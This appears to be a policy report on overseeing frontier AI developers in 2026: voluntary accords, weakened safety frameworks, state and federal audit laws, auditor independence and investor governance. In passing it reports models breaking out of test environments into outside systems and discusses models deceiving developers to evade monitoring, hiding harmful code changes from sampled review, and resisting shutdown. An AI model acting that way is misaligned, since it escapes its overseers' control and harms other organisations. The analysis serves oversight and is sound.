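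Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no new regulatory requirements (Infosecurity Magazine). The signatories accepted that turning the four layers into law may make sense. Trump also set up a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, to oversee AI. In October it told developers to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). The task force has no statutory authority (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*), so it has little power to enforce this warning.

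The accord originally contained no dates. The task force and the six companies agreed on some at a meeting on 3 December 2026. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

| Deadline | What each company committed to |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up its own model-safety team, engage an outside auditor, and publish a dated plan for technical controls |
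| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum standards for those controls, and try to convene an independent board committee that checks compliance |

The auditors will therefore start work up to a month before the companies have to settle the audit standards, and they have no deadline for finishing. The promise about the board committee is also weaker than the others. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, the White House wrote only that the companies "will aim" to have the committee meet by then.

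The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, likes the accord's flexibility, especially that companies can choose their own auditors. But it asks who decides whether controls are "robust", what sanctions a company could face, and whether a favourable audit would protect it. Cato suggests that the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, might be able to punish a company that broke a public promise. A new developer that had never signed the accord would have made no such promise. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that the accord sets no common auditor or testing method, so six companies could each pass a different audit.

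### What happened to the pledges of 2023

Fifteen companies made voluntary commitments to the Biden administration in 2023. There were eight commitments, including testing models and protecting their weights, and Apple joined in 2024. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored all 16 companies on what each had published by the end of 2024.

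The average was 53 per cent. Apple came last with 13.3 per cent. Five of the six signatories of the 2026 accord had also signed in 2023, and they did better than average apart from Nvidia:

- OpenAI scored 83.3 per cent.
- Anthropic scored 80.0 per cent.
- Google scored 76.7 per cent.
- Meta scored 66.7 per cent.
- Nvidia scored 50.0 per cent.

The companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, averaging 17 per cent, and 11 of them, including Meta and Nvidia, scored zero. (Wang and colleagues also give this average as 22.9 per cent, but the scores they report for individual companies fit only the lower figure.) Anthropic was the only company to describe a programme against insider threats. Only Google and Inflection got credit for empowering their trust and safety teams, which is the indicator closest to the accord's second layer.

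The scores show how little an outsider could confirm more than a year after most companies signed. A low score does not prove that a company broke its commitments, because the companies had mostly not promised to publish evidence, and a firm may have good reasons to keep its security arrangements private. Wang and colleagues blame the design of the pledges, under which nobody had the job of monitoring what the companies did. They recommend pledges that name the evidence that would count as compliance, and a progress report after, for example, six months.

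The Trump administration rescinded Biden's AI order but left these commitments in place. The 2026 accord improves on them by adding an auditor, a board committee and now some deadlines. But none of its four layers requires anyone to publish the auditor's findings, so a later study of compliance might run into the same difficulty.

### Safety frameworks

The accord also doesn't specify when a company has to stop. Safety frameworks, developers' written plans for which risks they will test for and how they will respond, are meant to decide this in advance. Their central element is the "if-then commitment", which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes as a protocol that triggers a specific response when a model reaches a stated capability. In the example of the Monday release, a framework might forbid release if the model could give expert help with biological weapons and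 the safeguards had not passed a certain test. The risk staff could then point to a rule that the chief executive had approved months earlier, when no release date was at stake.

Twelve developers published safety frameworks after an AI summit in Seoul in 2024, although a few had them before. Anthropic calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy. In the first version, from September 2023, Anthropic promised to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if it could not keep up with its own safety procedures (quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*). GovAI, a research centre in Oxford, explains in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that the pause would have applied to deployment as well as development.

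Anthropic dropped the promise in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026. According to Firstpost, the company cited "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive told TIME it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

The argument has some force, because a developer that pauses alone takes the whole loss, and the public gains little if a less careful rival takes the lead. But a promise to pause is useful only when a company would rather continue, usually because of competition. Anthropic's reasoning is therefore also an argument against relying on voluntary commitments to pause, including its own. The current version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), relies more on published risk reports, with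 sections on how Anthropic selects outside reviewers and what access they get.

Other changes got less attention. In its first framework, from December 2023, OpenAI promised to "continue to enable external research and government access". In the second version, from April 2025, only a clause on third-party testing remains, and OpenAI decides when to apply it. OpenAI did not include this among the 12 items in its list of changes. Google DeepMind once defined a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research as progress "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020–2024 rates". It later changed the wording to "substantially accelerating from historical rates", which gives no figure to check, yet the company described its thresholds as "sharpened" in its announcement.

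These two examples come from *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), the most thorough study of how frameworks change. Zhu followed 710 commitments through 12 revisions at seven developers. Of the 306 existing commitments that changed materially, 230 (75 per cent) became weaker, disappeared or moved to another document. Developers also added 173 commitments, 57 of them in a single revision at Meta. If the additions count as changes, those 230 make up a little under half of all changes.

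Zhu then asked whether a reader of the company's own account of each revision would have learned of the change:

- For 64 per cent of material changes, the account did not identify the specific change and its direction.
- For 30 per cent, it did not mention even the general type of commitment.
- Accounts missed 70 per cent of weakened commitments but only 52 per cent of strengthened ones.

These percentages exclude xAI's revisions because xAI published no account of its changes. Anthropic usually publishes a marked-up copy showing every edit, but did not for version 3.0, its largest revision. By the strict measure, its account left out 58 of 86 material changes.

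Zhu designed the coding scheme and settled the disputes, and the other coders were all Claude models, so nobody has independently checked the judgements. The percentages also depend on how finely one divides a document, and the 64 per cent falls to 49 when counted by section. The finding that most changed commitments got weaker held in every recount, including one that left out each developer in turn.

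A company can weaken its safety document without weakening its practice. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) finds that xAI and Google DeepMind loosened commitments without clear justification, but cautions that a company might simplify its public text while tightening its procedures, or correct a badly calibrated promise. Outsiders can't tell which happened without a list of changes and the reasons for them. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* is harsher, accusing all three leading developers of having walked back or worked around their own commitments over the past two years. Zhu's examples support the charge of walking back.

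### Duties under state and European law

Legislators have turned some of these voluntary practices into duties for the largest developers.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, but framework and audit duties from 1 January 2028 |
| Written safety framework | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days, or 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger | 72 hours | 72 hours |
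| Whistleblower protection | Yes | Not in the final act | Yes |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes |

The entries for New York draw on MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*. Those for Illinois draw on Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. New York has also given a new office in its Department of Financial Services the power to make detailed rules (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026).

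The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) is the only one of the three laws already in force. Large developers must publish and follow a framework that covers their thresholds for dangerous capabilities, security for unreleased weights, use of outside testers and internal governance. Misleading the public about compliance is also illegal, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. If a company's framework forbids a release and the chief executive goes ahead anyway, the state's attorney general can seek a penalty.

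The company still writes the framework, however, and can change an inconvenient rule as long as it publishes the new text and a justification within 30 days. ARI complains that no law yet requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate for the risks.

Zhu criticises a narrower problem that is easier to fix. California's law requires developers to explain why they changed a framework, but not to list what they changed. Companies' accounts failed to identify 67 per cent of material changes in the five revisions published after the law took effect, compared with 60 per cent in the three before it. Eight revisions are too few to say whether the law had any effect. Zhu would require developers to list every material change and its direction, and a regulator could check the list by comparing the two versions.

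In the EU, developers can sign a code of practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. Zhu reports that signatories must assess their frameworks at least every 12 months, send each update to the European Commission's AI Office within five business days, and explain what changed and why. The act itself requires developers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents without undue delay, and it extends the EU's whistleblower protection to people who report breaches.

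California's definition of a reportable incident is surprisingly narrow. A "critical safety incident" must involve one of four things:

- somebody steals, alters or gains access to the model's weights, and this leads to death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk leads to actual harm (the law defines such risks by the same numbers of casualties and dollars as the FRONTIER Act);
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
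- a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to bring out such behaviour, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

The break-in at Hugging Face injured nobody, so only the item on deception could apply, and OpenAI could argue that its models bypassed a barrier without deceiving anyone. The deadline also runs from the day a developer discovers an incident, and Anthropic took seven months to notice that an early version of Opus 4.6 had entered another organisation's system.

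Employees may notice problems early. California forbids developers to punish or silence staff who report a breach of the law, or a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk, to the state attorney general, federal authorities or a responsible manager. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. But the protection covers only employees who assess or manage the risk of critical incidents, so an engineer on a product team who noticed something alarming would have to rely on more general employment law.

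### Whether a duty to plan changes conduct

These laws mostly require companies to plan and report, and let them decide how much safety to achieve. Some evidence from another field suggests this can work. In a 2007 study, the economist Lori Bennear looked at American states that required manufacturing plants to review their use of toxic chemicals and write pollution prevention plans. Plants subject to these rules cut their toxic releases more than other plants did, and were more likely to reduce pollution at its source.

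AI safety differs from pollution in two ways that probably weaken the effect. First, toxic waste costs money, so a manager who has to look for ways to cut it may find savings, whereas a developer that looks for dangers may find reasons to delay a product. Second, plants reported their releases in pounds to a public federal inventory, which let Bennear measure the results. AI developers have no comparable figure to report, so a company could write excellent plans for years without anyone knowing whether its models had become safer.

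Schuett found no high-quality study of whether the three lines of defence model reduces risk. The closest was a survey of 37 heads of internal audit at multinational companies in Germany. Managers of units that the auditors had examined perceived a greater fall in risk than managers of other units, but their perceptions are weak evidence that risk actually fell.

### Models at work inside the company

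Most of these controls were designed around a release, which has a date and requires a decision. Internal deployment often has neither. A research team tries a new model on one task, finds it useful and gives it more work, and by the time anyone asks whether this use is safe, the company may depend on it.

Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that Claude had led 26 per cent of its AI research and development work in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. Humans supervised the work. The exact share is uncertain because the estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models.

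California's law requires a developer's framework to describe how the developer decides whether to use a model "extensively internally" and how it manages the risk that a model will get round oversight. Large developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. Illinois will require similar summaries, according to Illinois Senate Republicans' *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026).

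On a three-month schedule, California would have received about two such summaries while Claude's share rose from almost nothing to a quarter. The state keeps these summaries confidential, which makes it easier to be candid but means that only a few officials can notice a worrying trend.

Internal use also changes what the three lines can see. If a model leads a piece of research, the research lead who answers for its risks may know the work mainly through the model's own summary. The risk staff then see only what the lead passes on from an account that is already selective.

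Reading samples of the work directly would help. Suppose a model makes 1,000 changes to a company's code every day and reviewers closely read 100 of them, picked at random. If the model hides one harmful change among the 1,000, the reviewers have a 10 per cent chance of reading it. If it does this every day for 20 days, they have an 88 per cent chance of reading at least one harmful change. If they recognise only half of the harmful changes they read, their chance of catching at least one falls to 64 per cent. Sampling therefore works fairly well when a model makes harmful changes repeatedly, but it would probably miss a single one.

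Companies will be tempted to have models do the reviewing too, because only a model can read everything. But a model might overlook its own misconduct or that of a copy. Using a different model from the same developer may not solve this. When Zhu had two other Claude models code a sample of framework changes, their agreement with each other on the hardest judgement was 0.79, where 1 is perfect, but their agreement with the study's final codes was only about 0.6. The sample was small and the task did not involve misconduct, but the result suggests that models from one company can share blind spots. A reviewing model from another developer would be more independent, though many companies would hesitate to show their research to a competitor's model.

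Whistleblower protection also loses some of its value as models take over more of the work, because it depends on employees seeing wrongdoing and fewer of them will see each piece of work. A rule that no model may edit the logs, monitors or permissions that govern it does not depend on witnesses. Internal audit could check compliance without having to judge the model's intentions.

### Controls that report to the person they constrain

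Every internal control ultimately depends on someone who might want to ignore it. The chief risk officer reports to the chief executive, who usually sets the officer's budget and can fire them. California's anonymous channel for employees sends their complaints to the company itself. Under the accord, each company forms its own internal team and hires its own auditor.

Internal audit is the usual way to monitor management because it reports to the board. But Schuett cites research from other industries finding that people often see internal auditors as teaming up with management instead of monitoring it. Schuett attributes this mainly to how companies set up the function and whom they hire. It can help to have a board committee, rather than the chief executive, decide the head of audit's pay and dismissal. The committee's independence depends on who chooses the directors, which varies widely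 between developers.

Outsiders can also look for evidence that a control has ever constrained anyone. A regulator or auditor could ask for every objection that the risk staff raised in the past year, what the chief executive decided and how long the decision took. In the example of the Monday release, these records would show whether the tester's finding reached the risk staff before the launch, and who decided to go ahead. If a company has released a dozen models and has no objections on record, the auditor should interview the testers.

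## Outside auditors and government examiners

The staff who run a company's internal controls ultimately report to people who can overrule them, so most proposals add an outside check. Assurance means that someone outside the company checks whether its controls exist, work and are sufficient. It covers both compliance (whether the company follows its own plan) and adequacy (whether the plan is good enough).

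Suppose a developer promises in its safety framework to ask every new model 100 questions about dangerous biology, and to hold back any model that answers more than 80 correctly. A new model answers 70, and the responsible executive signs the release. An auditor checking compliance finds the test, the score and the signature in order. A biologist then gives a few students the same model connected to a search tool, and they solve problems that normally need a specialist. The company complied with its framework, but the framework was inadequate because the threshold was too high and the test left out a tool that customers will have.

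OpenAI was not running its monitors on the hacking tests that led to the Hugging Face break-in. If a company's written plan requires monitors only for customer traffic, auditors who check compliance flawlessly will still not report that internal tests lack them.

ARI would let private firms check compliance, since that means comparing conduct with a published text. It would let only the government judge adequacy, because that judgement feeds into the next set of rules.

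### What an auditor needs to see

Outsiders can already test any public model by sending it prompts, but the results are less informative than they seem. Hadfield gives the example of an auditor who checks whether a chatbot would encourage a user to harm themselves. The auditor can't tell how often real users send such prompts, or which filters and extra training produced the answers. The company may change the model the next day, or send the auditor's prompts to a different model from the one most customers use.

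Each further kind of access answers a different question:

| Access | What the auditor can find out |
|---|---|
| The model with its safeguards switched off | What a thief or a successful jailbreak would get |
| Logs of internal tests and alerts | Whether the monitors were running, and who saw a warning |
| Staff, interviewed without their managers | Which objections the company overruled |
| A list of models in internal use, with their permissions | Dangers from models that the company never plans to sell |
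| Training records | What the training rewarded |

Testing a model and inspecting a company catch different failures. ARI notes that a test can reveal that a model has crossed a danger threshold and the developer has not responded, while an inspection can reveal that the developer never ran the test. An inspector who reads only documents would miss an ability that nobody at the company had looked for, and testing the model alone would not reveal that on-call staff had dismissed an alert.

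Giving auditors access also creates a security risk. Each auditor who holds a copy of an unsafeguarded model gives thieves another place to steal it from, and an auditor who works for several developers is a weak point they share, as the test contractor Irregular was in the summer. Reading the most sensitive material on the company's premises reduces this risk.

The amount of material also makes auditing difficult. Krishnan (2026), in *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After 'Rogue AI' Incident*, reports that METR's president, Chris Painter, told a Senate hearing that agents now do too much work too quickly for humans to supervise in detail, so companies often rely on AI systems to monitor other AI systems. Auditors will face the same logs with fewer staff, so they will have to sample them or use models too.

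### Resident government examiners

The Federal Reserve, the American central bank, keeps standing teams of supervisors for the largest banks. ARI would have a dedicated team examine each AI developer's practices in the same way, while other federal staff test its models. A standing team doesn't have to rely on a yearly visit that the company can prepare for. Incident reports and whistleblowers could also prompt extra examinations.

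ARI argues that the government has to start alone because no healthy market in private verifiers exists. Its scheme has three phases:

1. The government conducts every examination.
2. The government and one accredited private verifier, which the developer selects, both examine each area of risk.
3. Two accredited verifiers examine each area. The developer selects one and the government assigns the other.

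An area would move to the next phase only when officials certify, against fixed criteria, that it has enough accredited verifiers. In every phase, the government would keep conducting some examinations itself so that its staff stay competent and can check the private work. If two examiners reached markedly different results, the regulator would investigate.

ARI lists five areas of risk: weapons of mass destruction and explosives, hacking, automated AI research, large-scale manipulation, and loss of control. In the third phase, one developer could therefore face ten examinations in each cycle, and five developers could face 50 between them. ARI would bring in private firms because it expects the government to run short of staff time before it runs short of skill.

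That shortage may be less severe than it sounds while the industry stays so small. Placing 30 resident examiners at each of five developers, at a full cost of $500,000 a year each, would come to $75 million a year, less than Anthropic alone now spends on compute in a day. The harder part would be finding 150 people who can question a frontier researcher's judgement, which is difficult at any salary. Resident examiners may also grow too close to the company they watch.

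### The FRONTIER Act and its June draft

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft of *The Great American AI Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). It would have required large developers to hire a licensed "independent verification organization" to check both compliance and adequacy every six months. CAISI would have issued the licences, with a budget of $100 million a year for all its work.

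*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) explains that the draft was then split into 11 bills so that each could go to the right committee. The safety provisions became the FRONTIER Act, and the version that went to the U.S. House of Representatives in July changed the audit scheme considerably.

| | June draft | July bill |
|---|---|---|
| Who checks compliance | A licensed verifier, every six months | Any competent firm without financial ties to the developer, every year |
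| Who judges adequacy | The same verifier | A licensed verifier, at least every six months, but only for the very largest developers |
| Who issues licences | CAISI | A new under secretary of commerce |
| When verification starts | One year after the law passes | One year after the first suitable verifier gets a licence, or later for new entrants |
| Verifier's licence if models it approved prove unsafe | Officials must revoke it | The verifier keeps it if it found the problem, recommended an adequate fix and the developer ignored it |
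| Maximum penalty for developers | $1m per violation per day | The same |

The July bill clearly improves the revocation rule by protecting verifiers that report problems. Under the June draft, a verifier could have lost its licence because a developer ignored its warnings.

Other changes weaken the scheme. A developer that is large but not very large would need someone to confirm that it follows its framework, but would not need an outside verifier to judge whether the framework is good enough. The under secretary would set minimum requirements for frameworks, which would partly fill this gap. The new starting date would also let the Commerce Department delay verification indefinitely by licensing nobody. Even if the bill became law on 1 January 2027 and officials issued the first licence on 30 June, when the rules would be due, companies would have until mid-2028 to hire a verifier.

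The bill gives verifiers broad access to unredacted records, staff and systems, and covers risks from models used internally. Any security restriction must be narrow, and the verifier must describe every material limit on its access in its report. The yearly compliance auditor is in a weaker position because the developer may forbid it to take notes or copies. The verifier's report goes to the government and the developer at the same time, whereas the compliance auditor's goes to the developer first.

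Verifiers would judge adequacy against a standard that the bill calls "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", which a developer meets if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a verifier expects a model to bring $10 billion of benefits and thinks the worst plausible accident would cost $1 trillion. On a simple reading, the model passes if the chance of that accident is below 1 per cent. Many people would consider a chance just under 1 per cent far too high for a single product. Honest verifiers could also disagree about the probability by a factor of a hundred, because there is no agreed method for estimating it.

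A verifier that finds a plan inadequate can recommend changes. The developer has 14 days to reply in writing, and the verifier then has a week to give an opinion on the reply. The bill sets penalties for refusing access or misreporting, but not for rejecting the recommendations. The under secretary's rules could still make some of them compulsory. A court order to comply would be a stronger threat than the fines, which are small for companies of this size. Anthropic's compute costs about $108 million a day, so a $1 million daily fine would add less than 1 per cent to that.

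Supporters and critics disagree about the verifiers' independence. Fathom, an organisation that promotes independent verification, praises the bill for licensing competing verifiers and letting the government revoke the licence of a verifier whose work proves unreliable. Germer (2026) argues in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI* that oversight begins too late without records made as events happen and truly independent verification. The point about records is fair, because the bill requires companies to keep audit reports and their supporting materials for years but does not list the logs and alerts that a developer must save.

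CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that a top OpenAI executive has endorsed the measure. On 4 December 2026, Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* found no clear consensus in Congress on which ideas would make it into final legislation. Senator Maria Cantwell, who may chair the Senate Commerce Committee once Democrats take control, wants independent audits before a developer releases a covered model, according to MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*. Under the FRONTIER Act's minimum timetable, a developer could release a model just after one report and wait nearly six months for the next. Verifiers would have to report sooner if they decided their earlier findings no longer held, or if the under secretary ordered an extra assessment, for example after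 a substantial change to a model.

### Regulatory markets

Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, have proposed giving private bodies a larger role. In their "regulatory market", the government would set an outcome, for example that a model must not help a terrorist group build a biological weapon more than existing tools do. Licensed private regulators would compete to turn that outcome into tests and procedures. Each developer would have to choose one of these regulators and follow its rules.

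The closest American precedent is FINRA, a private body that writes and enforces rules for securities brokers under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission. FINRA has a monopoly, whereas Hadfield wants several regulators because competition should attract investment in better tests, which governments have struggled to develop. Competition also makes the threat to revoke a regulator's licence credible, because developers can move to another regulator.

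A private regulator would have a reason to be lenient, since developers choose it. Hadfield answers that its market share would fall to zero if officials found that it had failed to achieve the outcomes the government set. She concedes that the scheme depends on the government's ability to make that finding. Officials can do so for some products, such as self-driving cars, which have accidents often enough for accident rates to be compared. But a regulator whose rules allowed a one-in-a-thousand annual risk of a catastrophe would have a 99 per cent chance of seeing none in ten years. Officials would have to examine its methods instead of its results, and would need much of the expertise that the market was meant to supply.

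*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes a voluntary version, in which private bodies authorised by the government would certify developers that meet a heightened standard of care. Certified developers would be protected from lawsuits over harm that customers cause by misusing their models. Dean Ball, who co-wrote the earlier case for company-based triggers and was a fellow at Fathom at the time, thought a central regulator would adapt too slowly and wanted several bodies to compete on cost and technical standards.

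The liability protection is the most disputed part of this idea. A victim could lose a claim because a private body, chosen by the developer from several competitors, had approved the developer's practices. ARI would not let any examination give a developer immunity or even a presumption in its favour. Ball limits the protection to misuse and leaves civil rights and consumer protection laws alone. But this limit weakens the incentive to be examined where oversight of the company matters most. The offer would have given OpenAI little reason to submit its internal tests to a private body, since it would not have covered the Hugging Face break-in, where no customer had misused anything.

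The FRONTIER Act protects verifiers, rather than developers, from liability. Victims of a catastrophe could sue a licensed verifier that had assessed the model involved only for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct, which they would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. Supporters of such protection usually argue that few firms would enter the market if one mistake could bankrupt them. ARI accepts some protection while the government is examining the same risks itself, but would withdraw it once the public depends on private verifiers' assessments. That seems the better rule, because a careless verifier would otherwise risk little more than its licence.

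### Who pays the auditor

The best evidence on this question comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. The state required many industrial plants to hire private auditors to measure their pollution, and the plants chose and paid the auditors themselves. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year randomised trial with 473 plants. In the control group, 240 plants kept the usual arrangement. For the other 233, the researchers made four changes:

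- They assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a fixed fee.
- A separate technical team measured some of the same pollutants again.
- In the second year, the auditor's pay depended partly on accuracy.

Under the usual arrangement, auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit for particulate matter, the dust and soot from chimneys, but the repeat measurements showed that 59 per cent did. Many of the false readings fell just below the limit. Under the new rules, auditors were 80 per cent less likely to falsely report that a plant was within the limit. The plants also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and most of the reduction came from the worst polluters.

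Some auditing firms worked in both groups, and they reported more honestly under the new rules. This suggests that the payment system corrupted the audits more than the auditors' character did. But the researchers introduced the changes as a package, so the trial can't establish how much each change contributed.

Measured against those four changes, the AI schemes differ widely:

| Scheme | Who picks the auditor | Where the money comes from | Who checks the auditor's work |
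|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat, new rules | Researchers, at random | Central pool | Separate team, on a sample |
| White House accord | The company | The company | No arrangement announced |
| FRONTIER Act, compliance audit | The company | The company | No routine repeat |
| FRONTIER Act, verifier | The company, among licensed firms | The company | Under secretary can order a repeat |
| ARI, third phase | The company picks one, the government the other | Developers' fees, through a fund that the regulator runs | Government examines a share itself |

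The FRONTIER Act bars developers from making an auditor's payment depend on the audit's result, but a developer can hire a different auditor the next year, which weakens the rule. ARI's fund and its government-assigned examiner come much closer to the Gujarat reforms, though the developer would still choose half of its examiners.

The trial's results apply only partly to AI, because auditors of frontier AI have very few potential clients. An auditor in Gujarat who upset one plant could look for work at hundreds of others. An AI auditor with five equal clients would lose a fifth of its income by losing any one of them. ARI would cap the share of revenue that a verifier may earn from a single developer, but a cap below 20 per cent would rule out any firm that served only those five. Random assignment is also less effective in such a small market, because the same auditors and developers would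 keep meeting. Auditors may also hope for a job at a developer, so ARI would restrict moves between the two.

The Gujarat team could also check an auditor by measuring the same pollutant again. A second team could similarly check an AI audit by rerunning a hacking test on a saved copy of the model or rereading a sample of logs. But nobody has an instrument that measures whether a safety plan is adequate. The trial therefore supports independent payment more strongly for compliance audits and capability tests than for judgements of adequacy, where an honest auditor might still be wrong.

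Accurate reports matter only if somebody acts on them. The worst polluters in Gujarat had the most to fear from the state's penalties. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, said outside testers of AI "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools", according to Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026). A paper she co-wrote also warns that audits aimed at catastrophic risk may miss harms to civil rights.

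### The auditors available in late 2026

The companies that signed the White House accord have promised to engage outside auditors by 31 December, but there are few to choose from. METR, the non-profit that reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report, has the clearest record of investigating a developer's conduct as well as its models. CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute test models before release, but they are government offices, so developers cannot hire them. Irregular builds test environments for several developers, so it could hardly audit the incidents that they helped to cause. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute campaigns for compulsory audits of all frontier developers.

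A large accounting firm could check sign-offs and reporting lines, but would need new staff to judge whether a test of a model was any good. The FRONTIER Act addresses this by requiring compliance auditors to have experience of employing or contracting people with technical expertise in frontier safety.

So far, most access has depended on what developers agreed to share. Broadband Breakfast describes CAISI's work with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind as voluntary. METR's request for documents helped uncover a fourth Claude break-in, but it still has to argue for access to the models involved in an incident and to their training data.

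The companies could improve on this now, without waiting for Congress. Their contracts could adopt the FRONTIER Act's rule that a verifier must describe every material limit on its access, and let the auditor publish that description. Readers could then tell whether a favourable report came from someone who had seen the internal models and the alert logs, or only the written plan.

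## Owners, investors, lenders and other funders

The people who own and finance an AI developer can sometimes replace a chief executive who ignores a report that the company's safety plan is inadequate, which the outside auditor who wrote the report cannot do. In an ordinary American company, shareholders elect the directors, and the directors hire and fire the chief executive. Lenders and investors can write conditions into their contracts, and shareholders can sue or put proposals to a vote. At Anthropic and OpenAI, a separate body with a duty to the company's mission chooses some or all of the directors.

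### What funders can demand

Loan and investment contracts can include almost any terms both sides accept, but lenders mostly ask for ones that protect repayment. UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments* describes a March 2026 deal under which Anthropic may cover some lease payments by issuing up to $42 billion of notes to Broadcom. If Anthropic misses certain revenue conditions, the interest rate rises from 9 to 13 per cent and Broadcom can convert the notes into shares at 85 per cent of the market price. On the full $42 billion, the higher rate would cost an extra $1.7 billion a year, so holding back a profitable model could raise Anthropic's borrowing costs.

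A lender could charge an AI company a higher interest rate for any year in which no outside auditor examined the company's internal tests. Some banks already vary the interest on sustainability-linked loans according to the borrower's environmental results.

Investors have also used their money to remove a constraint. OpenAI once capped the profits its investors could earn. *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026), a study of OpenAI and Anthropic by two Harvard legal scholars, reports that the Japanese investor SoftBank made new funding conditional on OpenAI dropping the cap. OpenAI dropped it in 2025.

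Lawsuits give shareholders limited power over AI companies. Anthropic and OpenAI's operating company are both public benefit corporations (PBCs), whose directors must balance shareholders' profits, the interests of people the company affects, and a public benefit stated in its charter. Under Delaware law, only shareholders can sue to enforce that balance. In an unlisted PBC they need 2 per cent of the shares, but in a listed one a stake worth $2 million is enough. Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026 and ended the day worth roughly $1.75 trillion, according to the Associated Press. Two per cent of that would be $35 billion, so the listing greatly reduced the stake needed to sue.

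Such a suit is hard to win. The directors win if they were informed and disinterested, unless no person of ordinary, sound judgement would have approved their decision. Even directors who fail that test rarely owe damages unless they had a conflict of interest.

Shareholders can also sue over false statements, which gives a company a reason to be truthful about its safety work but not to do more of it. According to an opinion piece in Common Dreams that cites Reuters, Anthropic's draft prospectus warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and of models that might resist shutdown. Shareholders who lost money in such an event would find it hard to claim that they had not been warned.

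Shareholder proposals have an equally poor record. In August 2026 Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns over children's safety, after years of resisting activists who tried to raise the subject at its annual meetings, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*. The activists had spotted an expensive problem early, but Mark Zuckerberg controls most of Meta's votes, so they could not pass a proposal without his support.

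### Anthropic's trust before the share offering

Anthropic created its Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023. The trustees have no financial stake in the company, serve one-year terms and choose their successors in consultation with Anthropic. They include the former Federal Reserve chair Ben Bernanke, whose appointment Anthropic announced in 2026. In *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, Anthropic argued that the public cannot bargain with an AI developer over the harms it may suffer, so somebody should represent the public's interests. It expected the trust to focus on extreme events and leave ordinary commercial decisions alone.

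Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust holds Class T shares, which pay no dividends but give it the right to elect directors. The number it could elect grew as Anthropic raised money, and by April 2026 it had appointed four of the seven directors. One of them was Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and a co-founder, so the trust's majority depended on a member of management.

In the earlier example, where a tester finds a dangerous prompt on the Friday before a Monday release, Anthropic's trustees would have had no veto. If the chief executive wanted to go ahead, they would have had to:

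1. persuade their four directors to outvote the other three;
2. replace any director who refused;
3. rely on the new majority to overrule or dismiss the chief executive.

They would also have had to know about the problem. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, a LessWrong post about the company's charter, found that the trust was entitled to five days' notice before a sale of half or more of the voting power. Fried and Reiter mention no right to notice before a release.

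The charter allowed an unpublished agreement with investors to list matters that required either the consent of a particular investor-appointed director or 61 per cent of the board. Four of seven votes is only 57 per cent, so on those matters the trust's directors needed a fifth vote or that director's consent.

A sufficiently large supermajority of stockholders could also change the trust without the trustees' consent. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), written by the lawyers who designed the trust, described this power as a failsafe against the trustees. The required majority rose over time, but Anthropic did not publish it. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a 2024 post, raised the concern that this left the trust with no real power. More reassuringly, a reading of the charter found that Anthropic could not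 strip the Class T shares of their rights. Both could be true, since the charter protected the shares while the failsafe applied to the trust that held them.

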